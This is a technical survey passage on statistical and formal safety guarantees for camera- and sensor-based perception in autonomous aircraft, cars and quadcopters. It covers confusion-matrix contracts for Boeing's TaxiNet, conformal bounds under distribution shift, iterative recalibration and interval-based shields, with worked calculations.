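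In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) learned a bound on perception error for a real quadcopter that had to land on a pad. A conventional program located the pad by a printed marker in the camera image. The main source of error was a delay between the image and the measurement of the quadcopter's own position. From 5,000 recorded flight measurements, they trained a small network to output an ellipsoid that should contain the pad's true position. The training penalises ellipsoids that miss the pad. It also penalises unnecessarily large ones, because a large enough ellipsoid would always contain the pad.

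The quadcopter lands only if the ellipsoid fits in a 10 by 10 by 5 cm box. Otherwise it flies to the nearer surface of the ellipsoid and measures again. With the pad in ten random places, it landed correctly every time, while a version that treated every estimate as accurate succeeded once. Sun and colleagues do not guarantee that each new measurement is better than the last, so the method could in principle keep the quadcopter in the air indefinitely.

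Sun and colleagues also varied the number of images waiting in the camera's buffer, which increases the delay. The ellipsoid missed the pad in 0.19% of measurements with one image, as in the training data, and in 11.05% with five. Each setting had only about 300 measurements, so the lowest figure can reflect at most one miss, but the trend is clear. They interpret it as a sign that the ellipsoids are tight. A small change in a camera setting can therefore invalidate the contract even when the perception program is unchanged.

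*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses preimages to correct a car's estimates while it drives. For each estimate, the method computes a set of possible true states and gives the controller the riskiest one. If the car ahead could be anywhere from 20 to 28 m away, the controller uses 20 m.

Their safety theorem assumes that any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. This is reasonable for braking, because a car that brakes in time for an obstacle at 20 m also does so for one at 28 m. It is less reasonable for steering between two edges. Suppose the car in the lane example could be anywhere from 0.7 m left to 1 m right of the centre. The riskiest state is 1 m right, so the controller moves the car 0.5 m to the left. If the car was actually 0.7 m left, it ends up 1.2 m left of the centre. Miao and colleagues chose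 their measure of risk by trial and error, so the assumption is unproved for their car.

They tested the method in a driving simulator on three tracks, in six kinds of weather and with three steering controllers, for 54 scenarios in total. With perfect perception, the car completed all of them safely. With the real perception modules, it did so only in the nine scenarios with clear skies. With the correction, it safely completed those nine and 33 of the other 45. These trips took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception, so the car did not become safe simply by driving very slowly or stopping.

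In the 12 remaining scenarios, the car left its lane or hit the car in front. Miao and colleagues traced these failures to estimates for which the computed set did not contain the true state. On test data, the set had contained it 91.2% of the time. They expect any method that learns the preimage from data to have this conformance problem. The controller evidently mattered too, since nine of the 12 failures occurred with one of the three steering controllers and none with another, although all three used the same perception modules and inverse contract.

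## Writing a contract from measured error rates

A proof based on an error bound no longer applies once an estimate falls outside the bound, and the landing aircraft's module produced about 14 such estimates per flight. A contract can instead allow wrong estimates but limit how often each one may occur. Engineers can then use these frequencies to calculate the probability that the whole system fails.

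Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues did this in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) for the taxiing aircraft whose perception requirement the same group derived. Boeing is developing the taxiing system and its network, TaxiNet. The safety limits are again 8 m from the centre line and 35 degrees from its direction.

### Replacing the camera and the network with a table

This analysis divides position into five intervals. The aircraft counts as centred within 1.6 m of the line, left or right between 1.6 m and 4.8 m, and far left or far right beyond 4.8 m. Its heading counts as straight within about 11.7 degrees of the line's direction, and as left or right otherwise.

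Boeing supplied 11,108 images with known positions and headings. For each true interval s, Păsăreanu and colleagues counted how often TaxiNet reported each interval ŝ:

α(s, ŝ) = (images of s that TaxiNet reports as ŝ) / (all images of s)

| True state | Images | Reported left or far left | Reported centred or straight | Reported right or far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position far left | 398 | 61.8% | 38.2% | 0% |
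| Position left | 2,693 | 37.2% | 62.7% | 0.1% |
| Position centred | 4,084 | 1.0% | 84.2% | 14.8% |
| Position right | 3,304 | 0.1% | 33.9% | 66.0% |
| Position far right | 629 | 0% | 24.0% | 76.0% |
| Heading left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Heading straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Heading right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

Developers call such a table a confusion matrix and routinely produce one when they test a network. Here it serves as a contract whose assumption is that the images in operation come from the same distribution as the test images, and whose guarantee is that TaxiNet reports each interval with the listed probability. Developers can write this contract without describing images by a formula or analysing the network's inner workings, and the table stays small even when the network is large. The main alternative is to keep the network in the analysis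 and generate the camera images with a model.

### Two movements worked by hand

The table, the controller and the aircraft form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. At each step, the model draws an estimated position and an estimated heading from the rows for the true state. The controller turns these into a command, and the aircraft moves to its next state.

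The controller follows a fixed rule. If the estimated position is centred, it steers against the estimated heading, or goes straight if the estimated heading is straight. If the estimated position is left of the line, it turns right, or goes straight if the estimated heading already points right. If the estimated position is right of the line, it does the reverse.

Suppose the aircraft starts centred and straight, so that it should go straight. It turns right instead if TaxiNet reports it as centred but pointing left, or as left of the line and pointing straight or left:

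0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × (0.675 + 0.304) = 0.266

In the model, this turn leaves the aircraft right of the line and pointing right, so it should now turn left. A second right turn takes it past the heading limit. The same two kinds of estimate cause that turn, but their probabilities now come from the rows for an aircraft on the right that points right:

0.339 × 0.107 + 0.001 × (0.377 + 0.107) = 0.037

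The probability of both wrong turns is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%. The aircraft can also fail by turning left twice, but this adds about five in a million to the probability of failure, because TaxiNet almost never makes the error on a left-pointing aircraft that would cause this.

Repeating the calculation for a third movement gives a total risk of about 2.6%. Leaving the taxiway takes at least three movements in this model, and the aircraft has done so by this point in about 0.9% of runs. There are soon too many possible paths to work through by hand, so Păsăreanu and colleagues used PRISM, a model checker that computes probabilities. It took less than 0.1 seconds for a horizon of 30 steps. Finding the risk over an hour of operation raises further problems, because such small risks accumulate.

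### Why overall accuracy does not determine the risk

TaxiNet reports the correct heading interval in 70% of the images and the correct position interval in 62%. The 1% risk could not have been calculated from these two figures, because they do not show which wrong estimates the network gives in which states.

Suppose a retrained network differs from TaxiNet only on the 211 images where TaxiNet classifies a right-pointing aircraft as pointing left. The new network classifies it as straight. Both answers are wrong, so accuracy stays at 70%. But the risk over two movements falls from 0.98% to 0.013%, because the controller responds to "centred and straight" by going straight instead of turning further right.

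Accuracy also depends on the mix of images, as in the runway example. If all of Boeing's images had shown an aircraft pointing left, TaxiNet's heading accuracy would have been 95.7%.

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) had earlier reached a similar conclusion about two other common scores, using a Markov chain built from a confusion matrix. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its pedestrian reports that are correct. In the paper's example, a car must stop beside a pedestrian on the sidewalk and must not stop there otherwise. With higher recall and lower precision, the car was more likely to stop in both situations, so maximising either score could not satisfy both requirements. Some errors helped, because a fast car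 that mistook the pedestrian for another object still slowed down and could then stop more easily when it recognised the pedestrian.

An engineer can also use the calculation in reverse to set a limit for the contract. If the risk over two movements may be at most 0.5%, and the other probabilities stay roughly the same, TaxiNet may report "left" for at most about 5.4% of right-pointing aircraft, compared with 10.7% now. This limit addresses the dangerous error directly, whereas requiring 80% heading accuracy might not reduce it.

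### Rejecting doubtful images

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a guard that rejects images on which TaxiNet is likely to be wrong. Using 5,554 other images, they trained decision trees to find patterns in the network's internal values that occurred only when its estimate was wrong by more than 1 m or 5 degrees. If a new image produces one of these patterns, the system discards it and takes another. After a set number of rejections in a row (ten in their model), the system stops retrying and can switch to a safe mode.

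Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% pass the guard. Among those, heading accuracy rises from about 70% to 76% and position accuracy from 62.4% to 65.8%. The combined risk falls by a larger proportion, from 0.98% to 0.43%. The second figure uses the tables for accepted images, where the two wrong turns have probabilities of 0.237 and 0.018. The risk falls mainly because TaxiNet now reports "left" for only 4.8% of right-pointing aircraft, which would meet the 5.4% limit.

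The guard also rejects usable images. TaxiNet had the correct heading interval in 42% of the rejected images. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate a very small probability that the system gives up, but they assume that each new image has the same 17.9% chance of rejection regardless of the last result. If the light caused the first rejection, an image taken a moment later will probably fail too. Their model also keeps the aircraft in place while the system takes new images, whereas a real aircraft keeps rolling.

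### How many images the risk estimate rests on

Each percentage in the table comes from a limited number of images. TaxiNet classified 211 of the 1,972 images of right-pointing aircraft as "left", so a 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 9.3% to 12.1%. If only this rate varies, the risk over two movements lies between about 0.85% and 1.1%.

Păsăreanu and colleagues used a program called FACT to account for the uncertainty in all the rates. FACT replaces each probability with an unknown and derives a formula for the system's risk in terms of them. It then uses the image counts to set a range for each unknown and searches for the lowest and highest risk within those ranges. They computed intervals for the risk at confidence levels from 95% to 99%, which were narrower with the guard.

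The computation stopped at four steps because longer runs exceeded a two-hour limit. The model counts the starting position as a step, so this covers only three movements. With each additional step, the formula grows and its extremes become harder to find. To reach even four steps, Păsăreanu and colleagues had to treat every kind of error that never occurred in the data as impossible. Yet seeing no such error in 2,101 images is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.14%. In the one case where they could compute the intervals both with and without these errors, the difference was very small.

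### A separate table for each lighting condition

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided the Boeing images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91.25% in the bright images and 53.87% in the dark ones. The kinds of error also differed. When the aircraft was centred and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet reported the correct state in 964 bright images and "centred, pointing left" in 44. In the dark images, it reported the correct state in 499 and "centred, pointing left" in 621.

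They therefore built a table for each condition and calculated the risk over two 20-step stretches. The figures below are the highest risks for an aircraft that has at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight.

| Lighting in the two stretches | Risk of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
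| One table from all images | 30.7% |

The single table overstates the risk in bright light about tenfold and greatly understates it in the dark. An operator who relied on it would have no reason to restrict the system to bright conditions, where it works much better. These high percentages describe a simplified model, and Watson and colleagues recommend treating them with caution. The comparison between conditions is more informative than the absolute values.

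### Bounding the risk for any order of conditions

An operator often cannot predict how the light will change, so Watson and colleagues give a proof rule that covers every order of the listed conditions. They first summarise one stretch under each condition i with a vector bᵢ and a matrix Aᵢ. The vector lists the probability of failure from each starting state. The matrix lists the probability of moving from each starting state to each final state without failing. If x is the probability distribution over starting states, the probability of failure in the stretch is x · bᵢ.

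The rule needs a condition φ on that distribution, such as "the aircraft is centred with at least 90% probability", and a risk limit ε for one stretch. It has two premises, which must hold for every listed condition i and every distribution x that satisfies φ:

1. x · bᵢ ≤ ε
2. x · Aᵢ / (1 − x · bᵢ) also satisfies φ

The first premise limits the risk in the next stretch. The expression in the second is the distribution after the stretch if the system has not failed, so the next stretch again starts from a distribution that satisfies φ. If both premises hold, the total risk over k stretches, in any order, is at most

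1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

The system gets through each stretch with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever came before. To find a suitable φ, Watson and colleagues choose ε and let φ include every distribution from which the next stretch has a risk of at most ε in all conditions. This makes the first premise true automatically. A solver checks the second, and if that premise does not hold, they try a larger ε.

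They proved the rule's premises with ε = 0.306 for taxiing in any mixture of bright and dark stretches. The bound is 30.6% for one stretch, 51.8% for two and 97.4% for ten. In bright light alone they could use ε = 0.01, which lowers the bound for ten stretches to 9.6%.

The bound applies only if the first stretch starts from a distribution that satisfies φ. A 90% chance of starting centred and straight is not always enough. The calculated risk from such a start was 55.1% for two dark stretches, above the 51.8% the rule would allow.

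The second example is a simulated model racing car that navigates by laser distance measurements. The conditions are left turns, right turns and straight segments of track. The car fails if it hits the edge or takes more than 30 steps to complete a segment. For tracks with segments in any order, the smallest limit that worked was ε = 0.74, so the bound on the probability of failure over four segments is 99.5%. Without left turns, ε falls to 0.13. On straight segments alone, ε is zero, however long the track is.

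Even the lower of the two nonzero limits gives a loose bound. The bound is 42.7% for four segments without left turns, while a direct calculation for four right turns from a good starting position gave 6.9%. The corresponding calculation for four left turns gave 33.8%, so a developer can still see that the car needs work on left turns. The controller in this example is always given the correct segment type, which a real car would also have to detect.

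The taxiing bound also assumes that the light changes only between stretches and is always either bright or dark. Dusk would need its own table, or evidence that one of the existing tables covers it.

### Whether the images represent operation

The difference between bright and dark images shows how much the contract depends on assuming no distribution shift. If the test set contains mostly bright images and the aircraft taxis at night, adding more bright images will narrow the confidence interval around an error rate that does not apply at night.

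The images also have to be representative within each state. Only 398 show the aircraft far left and 629 far right, although a wrong command there can take it off the taxiway at once. Păsăreanu and colleagues also multiply the position and heading probabilities, which treats the two errors as independent. If TaxiNet gets the position wrong on an image, it may well get the heading wrong too. Watson and colleagues avoid this problem by listing position and heading together in their tables, but they need more images to fill all the entries.

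In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), Peper, Miao and colleagues propose a way to check whether measured error rates still hold in a new environment. They give each table entry an interval instead of a single value and calculate the system's risk for the worst values in those intervals. They then collect data in the new environment and estimate, for each state, the probability that its true error rates lie within the intervals. In a simulated navigation task, this probability was between 0.65 and 0.78 for new data from the original environment and zero for ten shifted environments.

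That test was easier because Peper and colleagues excluded smaller shifts that they could not classify with confidence. Their figures are also medians over all states, so the intervals may fit worse in nearly half of them. The safety theorem requires every state's error rates to lie within the intervals, which a median does not establish.

### How coarse states distort the risk

Coarse heading intervals can exaggerate the danger, as coarse position intervals did in the derivation of the taxiing requirement. TaxiNet probably mistakes right for left more often when the aircraft points 12 degrees to the right than when it points 34 degrees. At 12 degrees the aircraft has more room to turn right again, but the model counts every such turn as a failure.

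The size of the intervals can largely determine the result. In their navigation task, Peper and colleagues calculated a guaranteed success probability of 0.036 with square cells of side 1.0 and 0.9998 with cells of side 0.5. The simulated system was the same in both cases, and it always succeeded in test runs without a shift. A low guaranteed probability may therefore reflect a coarse model more than a dangerous system.

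Coarse cells can also make the result too optimistic. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, tested this with a simulated car that had to brake for a parked one. They used 181,000 images to measure how often a detector found the parked car at different distances, and calculated the probability of stopping in time. When they then ran the full simulation 500 times, the car crashed in 330 runs and stopped in time in the other 34%.

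With a single detection rate for each distance interval, the calculated range never contained the true probability at any interval width tested. Using confidence intervals for the rates solved the problem only when the distance intervals were narrow. A confidence interval covers the average rate within a distance interval, but the detector may do much worse at the far end than at the near end.

Their solution was to fit a smooth curve of detection rate against distance. Let δ be the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values within a distance interval, and let p₁ and p₂ be the ends of the confidence interval for the rate. The contract then allows any rate from

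p₁ − δ to p₂ + δ

With these wider limits, the calculated range contained the true probability for every width of distance interval, but for wide intervals the range was so broad that it gave little information. Narrow distance intervals reduce δ, but each contains fewer images, which widens the confidence interval. The guarantee depends on the curve capturing how much the rate varies, which Cleaveland and colleagues assume.

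### Errors that persist from one image to the next

The Markov chain draws a new estimate at every step, using only the current true state. In the hand calculation, TaxiNet's error at the first movement therefore did not make the same error more likely at the second. Pai made the same doubtful assumption about successive images of a taxiway sign.

Suppose that a low sun causes glare on 10.7% of taxi runs and that the glare lasts for the whole run. With glare, TaxiNet outputs "left" whatever the aircraft's true heading. Without glare, it never outputs "left" for an aircraft pointing right, but it does so for 22.1% of images of an aircraft pointing straight. Test images sampled evenly from such runs would give the published error rates, with TaxiNet outputting "left" for 10.7% of images of right-pointing aircraft and 30.4% (0.107 + 0.893 × 0.221) of images of straight ones.

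On a run with glare, however, the aircraft makes the first wrong turn with probability 0.852 and the second with probability 0.340. About 29% of these runs exceed the heading limit within two movements. Over all runs, the risk is 3.1% instead of the 0.98% that the Markov chain gives.

The chain becomes inaccurate after the first turn. Among aircraft that have just turned right by mistake, 34% are in glare, compared with 10.7% of all runs, but the table gives them all the average error rate for right-pointing aircraft. Adding more images to the same table would not reveal the problem, because the table does not record which images followed one another.

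One safe alternative to multiplying the probabilities is to use the smallest one as a limit. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* points out that a run of errors can be no more likely than its least likely member, and applies this to automatic braking. If there is less than one obstacle per 100 km, and the last estimate made in time for the car to stop is wrong less than once in 1,000 times, there is less than one collision per 100,000 km. This holds however strongly successive errors are related. For the two wrong turns, the same reasoning gives a limit of 3.7%, which holds in the glare example. The drawback is that this limit does not account for the benefit of having several chances to correct a mistake.

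A less pessimistic method is to include the lasting cause in the model. Watson and colleagues do this for light by keeping each stretch either bright or dark, whereas the single table in effect lets the light change at random from one step to the next. A separate table for glare would correct the example above. But their model still draws every estimate independently within each condition, so it would not account for a dirty lens or a misleading taxiway marking that nobody had listed as a condition.

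Engineers can look for such causes by counting how often the same error repeats in consecutive frames of uninterrupted recordings and comparing those counts with the Markov chain's predictions. *The missing link* allows the formula that connects single-frame errors to dangerous sequences to differ between conditions, since errors may persist in glare but not in ordinary daylight. A contract based on error rates should also limit how many consecutive frames may contain the same harmful error, much as the SMIRK requirements limit missed pedestrians in short sequences.

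## Keeping a statistical guarantee valid when the data distribution changes

The error rates in the TaxiNet tables hold only while the aircraft's images resemble those in the test set, and any other bound that engineers learn from measured errors has the same weakness. Engineers can relax this condition only by assuming something else, such as a limit on how much the errors may change or on how strongly pedestrians react to a car.

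### A bound from ranked errors

Split conformal prediction gives an error bound without a model of how the errors arise. Engineers run the trained module on calibration cases, which played no part in its training, and sort the errors by size. For K errors and a permitted failure probability ε, Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, give the bound as the error with rank

⌈(K + 1) · (1 − ε)⌉

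where the brackets mean "round up". With 199 errors and a target of 95%, the rank is 200 · 0.95 = 190, so the bound is the 190th smallest error. If that error is 0.4 m, the contract guarantees with 95% probability that an estimate is wrong by at most 0.4 m.

The rule works because, when engineers rank the error of a new case from the same source together with the other 199, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places. It therefore falls in the first 190 places with probability 190/200. The errors need not follow a bell curve or any other known distribution. With fewer than 19 errors, the required rank exceeds the number of errors and the method gives no finite bound.

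The guarantee formally requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. Successive frames from one drive are not exchangeable, so engineers usually keep only the largest error from each drive. A bound computed from 199 drives then holds throughout a new drive with 95% probability. This would help with the landing aircraft, whose estimates violated their contract about 14 times per flight. But the bound becomes wider, and each flight supplies only one data point.

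The 95% is an average over future cases and over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, but they have only one. For a single set of 199 errors, the true coverage (the share of future cases within the bound) follows a Beta distribution with parameters 190 and 10, which has a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. Roughly one set in 20 gives a bound with true coverage below 92.2%. With 1,999 errors, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 points.

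The guarantee also does not apply to a particular image or a rare condition on its own. Like an overall test score, it can hold even if the bound fails on every foggy drive, as long as fog is rare. Engineers who need a bound for fog have to calibrate it on foggy drives.

### Naming a family of distributions

A contract can allow for some change by assuming only that the distribution of errors in operation is within a distance r of the distribution of errors in calibration. The guarantee must then hold for every distribution within that distance. Since the distance compares errors, which are single numbers, the contract doesn't need to define a distance between collections of images.

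The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If it is at most 0.03, coverage, the probability that an error stays within the bound, can fall from 95% to 92% at worst. To keep coverage at 95%, engineers can calibrate for 98% and use the 196th smallest of the 199 errors as the bound. If the distance can reach 0.045, they need the largest error. For larger distances, 199 errors are too few to give a finite bound, and at 0.05 or above, no amount of data is enough.

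An f-divergence compares two distributions using the ratio of each outcome's new probability to its old one. The best-known example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averages the logarithm of this ratio over the new distribution. It is infinite if the new distribution includes outcomes that were impossible under the old one, so a limit on it allows existing errors to become more frequent but rules out errors that were previously impossible.

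The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability mass has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Its strictest version, the ∞-Wasserstein distance, is the furthest that any of the mass has to move. If that is at most 5 cm, adding 5 cm to the bound restores the guarantee. Total variation is poorly suited to such a change. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cm, moving all of them by 5 cm gives a total variation distance of about 0.20. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance, one of several that Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) consider in *When Environments Shift*, combines the two ideas by letting a small share of cases change in any way and the rest move by a limited amount.

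| Distance | Change it allows | Effect on the bound | Possible grounds for the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | A small share of cases changes in any way | Take a higher rank | Records of how rarely unfamiliar conditions occur |
| Kullback–Leibler | Familiar errors become more or less frequent | Take a higher rank | Forecasts of how often each known condition will occur |
| ∞-Wasserstein | Every error grows by a limited amount | Add that amount | Tolerances of the camera and its mounting |
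| Lévy–Prokhorov | Both the first and the third change | Take a higher rank, then add the amount | Both kinds of evidence |

A radius, which only limits how far the new distribution can be from the old one, discards information that the engineers may have. Suppose the share of drives in rain rises from 10% to 20%, while the distribution of errors within each type of weather stays the same. The total variation distance between the old and new error distributions is at most 0.10, so a bound that had 95% coverage still has at least 85%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is at most 0.044, which guarantees about 87%. Using the known change in the share of rain directly guarantees 90%, because no kind of error becomes more than twice as frequent, so the 5% of misses can at most double.

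### Changes that come from outside

A family of distributions that covers every condition a car may meet has a large radius and so gives a wide bound. Rahaman and colleagues make the family smaller by matching the calibration data to the current conditions. Their planner first observes a quantity describing them, such as traffic density. A generative model trained on errors from several conditions then produces artificial errors typical of the observed value. The planner calculates the conformal bound from these errors and adds a Wasserstein margin to allow for inaccuracy in the generative model.

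They tested this in a simulated two-lane corridor with two other moving agents, whose destinations changed between test environments. The observed quantity was the other agents' sideways speed. Five of the ten environments supplied training data for the generative model. When the planner fixed its whole route at the start and used a bound from a single original condition, it often violated the safety requirement. Using artificial errors without the margin also led to violations. With the margin, coverage stayed at the 90% target and safety was nearly perfect in all ten environments.

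The test favoured the method because a single measurable number described most of the change. The method may also be too slow. Rahaman and colleagues report that a planning step with enough artificial errors takes less than half a second, which they consider fast enough for real-time use, but the simulated vehicle's time step is an eighth of a second.

Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, apply the Wasserstein idea to the whole vehicle. A fast controller drives for as long as a cautious backup controller could still take over safely. To find the latest safe time to switch, the program simulates 1,000 runs for each candidate time, drawing random disturbances from the engineers' model. Real disturbances may differ from the simulated ones by up to β, and a disturbance that differs by one unit changes the vehicle's safety margin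 by at most L. A simulated run therefore counts as safe only if its margin is greater than L · β.

For a simple vehicle that had to avoid two obstacles, raising β from 0.01 to 0.5 increased the number of safe runs from 23 to 24 out of 25 and the average time to the goal from 7.5 to 10.1 seconds. The radius was correct by construction, because Cherenson and colleagues had created the engineers' model by moving each true disturbance by β. In a harder test, a simulated racing car faced disturbances taken from recorded laps. With a chosen radius of 0.25, the share of half laps it completed safely rose from 76% to 92% over 50 runs. The car's backup controller had no formal proof, so the method's full guarantee does not cover this experimental result.

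### Changes that the system causes itself

Suppose engineers measure a car's errors in predicting how pedestrians move, then program the car to add the resulting error bound to the distance it keeps from them. The car now passes pedestrians at a greater distance and sees them from other positions, and they respond to it differently. The calibration errors were measured before the car's driving changed. Because the bound and the controller depend on each other, the data distribution shifts even if the weather, the streets and the people stay the same.

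Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, construct a system that becomes unsafe because it uses its bound. (The abbreviations stand for control barrier functions and control Lyapunov functions, which controllers use to keep a system safe or stable.) The system starts at a position x between 0 and 1 and must not go below 0. The controller's model predicts that the speed equals the command u. In reality,

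speed = −(1 + x) · u

so a positive command moves the system towards the limit, although the model predicts the opposite.

During calibration the command is always −0.3, and the system moves away from the limit and is safe in every run. The largest difference between predicted and real speed in a run stays below 1.34 with 90% probability. A new controller is designed to stay away from the limit despite a model error of up to 1.34, so it commands at least 0.84. This takes the system past the limit in every run. The model error is at least 2.5 from the start, so coverage falls from 90% to zero. A model with the wrong sign is an extreme case that ordinary testing would probably expose, but it shows that a wider safety margin can do harm.

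### Recalibrating after each change

The obvious remedy is to recalibrate with the new controller and repeat until the bound settles. Binny and Dixit analyse when this happens, using one limit on how strongly the error distribution affects the bound and another on how strongly the bound affects the distribution. If the product of the two limits is below one, each round changes the bound less than the round before, and the bound converges to a value that matches the controller designed with it.

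Tests of the procedure used simulated vehicles that had to pass each other. Only one vehicle used a bound in the two-vehicle runs, while all of them did in the three-vehicle runs. One method used 1,000 calibration runs at once, and the others used 250 in each of four rounds. Without any bound, 43% of the two-vehicle runs and 35% of the three-vehicle runs ended in a collision.

| Method | Vehicles | Positions outside the bound (target) | Runs with a collision | Successful runs |
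|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calibration | 2 | 0.3% (15%) | 0% | 90.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 2 | 12.4% (15%) | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Repeated calibration and retraining | 2 | 4.1% (15%) | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| One calibration | 3 | 40.4% (10%) | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 3 | 11.0% (10%) | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated calibration and retraining | 3 | 7.1% (10%) | 0% | 97.0% |

A single calibration made the bound far too wide for two vehicles, which sometimes blocked each other, and far too narrow for three. An engineer therefore cannot assume that a shift caused by the system itself will leave the bound conservative. Repeated calibration alone narrowly missed the 10% target with three vehicles and did not raise the success rate. When Binny and Dixit continued calibrating beyond four rounds, the bound started to change again. The percentages also count individual predictions, an easier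 test than meeting the guarantee, which covers the largest error in a whole run.

Until the bound has converged, this procedure guarantees nothing, because each bound comes from the previous controller's runs. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, add a margin that makes every round safe:

1. Start with a bound r so large that it is certainly valid, and plan with it.
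2. Carry out the plan many times and compute the conformal bound q from the errors.
3. Add the most by which the errors could grow when the plan changes.
4. Plan again with the new bound r′ and return to step 2.

Step 3 is circular, because the change in the plan depends on r′. Let κ be the most by which the error can grow when the bound changes by one unit. The new bound then has to satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ · |r′ − r|

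If q is smaller than r, the smallest solution is r′ = (q + κ · r) / (1 + κ). For r = 2 m, q = 0.8 m and κ = 0.3, the new bound is 1.08 m, of which 0.28 m is the margin for the change of plan. If q stays the same, the next bound is 0.86 m.

The method also accounts for the chance that a single calibration set is unrepresentative. For a 90% target and 1,000 runs, the ordinary rule uses the 901st smallest error as the bound. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use the 939th, which gives 95% confidence that the bound from that set reaches 90% coverage. This confidence applies to each round separately, and over 20 rounds the 5% risks could add up to 100%. A developer who needs every round to be safe therefore needs much higher confidence in each, which takes more runs.

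In a simulation with a car and a pedestrian, the bound shrank to about 0.78 and coverage stayed at or above the target. A bound fixed at its first calibrated value, about 0.54, had coverage close to zero. Recalibrating without the margin also gave almost no coverage in the early rounds, and coverage recovered only after the bound had settled. In a second test, with a quadcopter flying among five others, the bound fell from 8 m to 3.82 m after one round and to 1.02 m after five, with coverage above 90%. But no method had a collision in this test, including those without the margin, apparently because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions.

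The assumption about how pedestrians react is now part of κ, which multiplies the sensitivity of other people's movements to the car's plan by the sensitivity of the plan to the bound. Engineers can calculate the second sensitivity but have to estimate the first from data. The proof of convergence requires κ below 1/3, but the quadcopter test used 0.6, so the theorem does not explain why the bound settled in that test. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also fix all the commands of a run in advance, which a real car would not do.

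A 2026 paper by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues extends the method to controllers that respond to the state during the run. In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles and a coverage target of 90%, coverage was 66.8% with a single calibration, 87.2% with recalibration but no margin, and 99.8% with the margin. All three kept the system safe in every run, including the two that missed the coverage target. In a pendulum-balancing test, a single calibration was enough. The sensitivity constant in the proof grows exponentially with the length of the run, and they acknowledge that the margin can become excessive for long runs.

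### Error intervals for each state

A new controller changes how often the aircraft is far to the right of the centre line, but not what the camera sees when the aircraft is there. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) records error rates separately for each true state, as in the TaxiNet tables, so the rates, unlike a conformal bound calculated from all images together, do not depend on how often the aircraft visits each state. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model in which the controller receives only uncertain information about the state.)

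Each rate gets an interval whose width depends on the number of images. A table with 16 states and 16 possible estimates has 256 intervals. To be 95% confident that all of them are correct, engineers can allow each one only a 0.02% chance of being wrong. At that level, the interval for how often TaxiNet classifies a right-pointing aircraft as pointing left widens from 9.3–12.1% to about 8–14%.

Scarbro and Mangal use these intervals to build a shield, a program that blocks commands too likely to be unsafe. The shield keeps a range for the probability that the aircraft is in each possible state. It updates these ranges with the model of the aircraft's movement after each command, and with the error intervals after each estimate. It permits a command only if the command is safe with at least a set probability for all error rates within the intervals.

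In a small example, a system is in state 1 or state 2, and the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The module now reports an estimate that occurs with a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. In the least favourable case, the probability of state 1 becomes

0.4 · 0.7 / (0.4 · 0.7 + 0.6 · 0.4) = 0.538

and in the most favourable case it becomes 0.871. If a command is safe only in state 1, the shield permits it at a threshold of 0.5 and blocks it at 0.6.

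For the taxiing aircraft, Scarbro and Mangal compared this shield with one that uses single error rates instead of intervals. They set each shield to the threshold that gave the fewest failures and ran 200 simulations of 20 steps. They counted a run as stuck when the shield blocked every command.

| Shield | True error rates | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rates | Random within the intervals | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
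| Intervals | Random within the intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Single rates | Chosen to cause failures | 37.5% | 14% | 48.5% |
| Intervals | Chosen to cause failures | 27% | 34.5% | 38.5% |

The intervals prevented some failures, but when the error rates were unfavourable, they did so partly by stopping the aircraft. Even with a threshold of 0.95 and a perfectly predictable aircraft, the formal guarantee gives only a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, probability of safety over 20 steps. The calculation was too slow for two larger systems, with 82 and 344 states, so Scarbro and Mangal used a faster approximation without the guarantee for those.

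They also tested a shield based on conformal prediction, using a different simulated perception module for the taxiing aircraft. At its most cautious setting, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs but got stuck in 85.5%. The interval shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. Neither shield is close to usable with a module this inaccurate.

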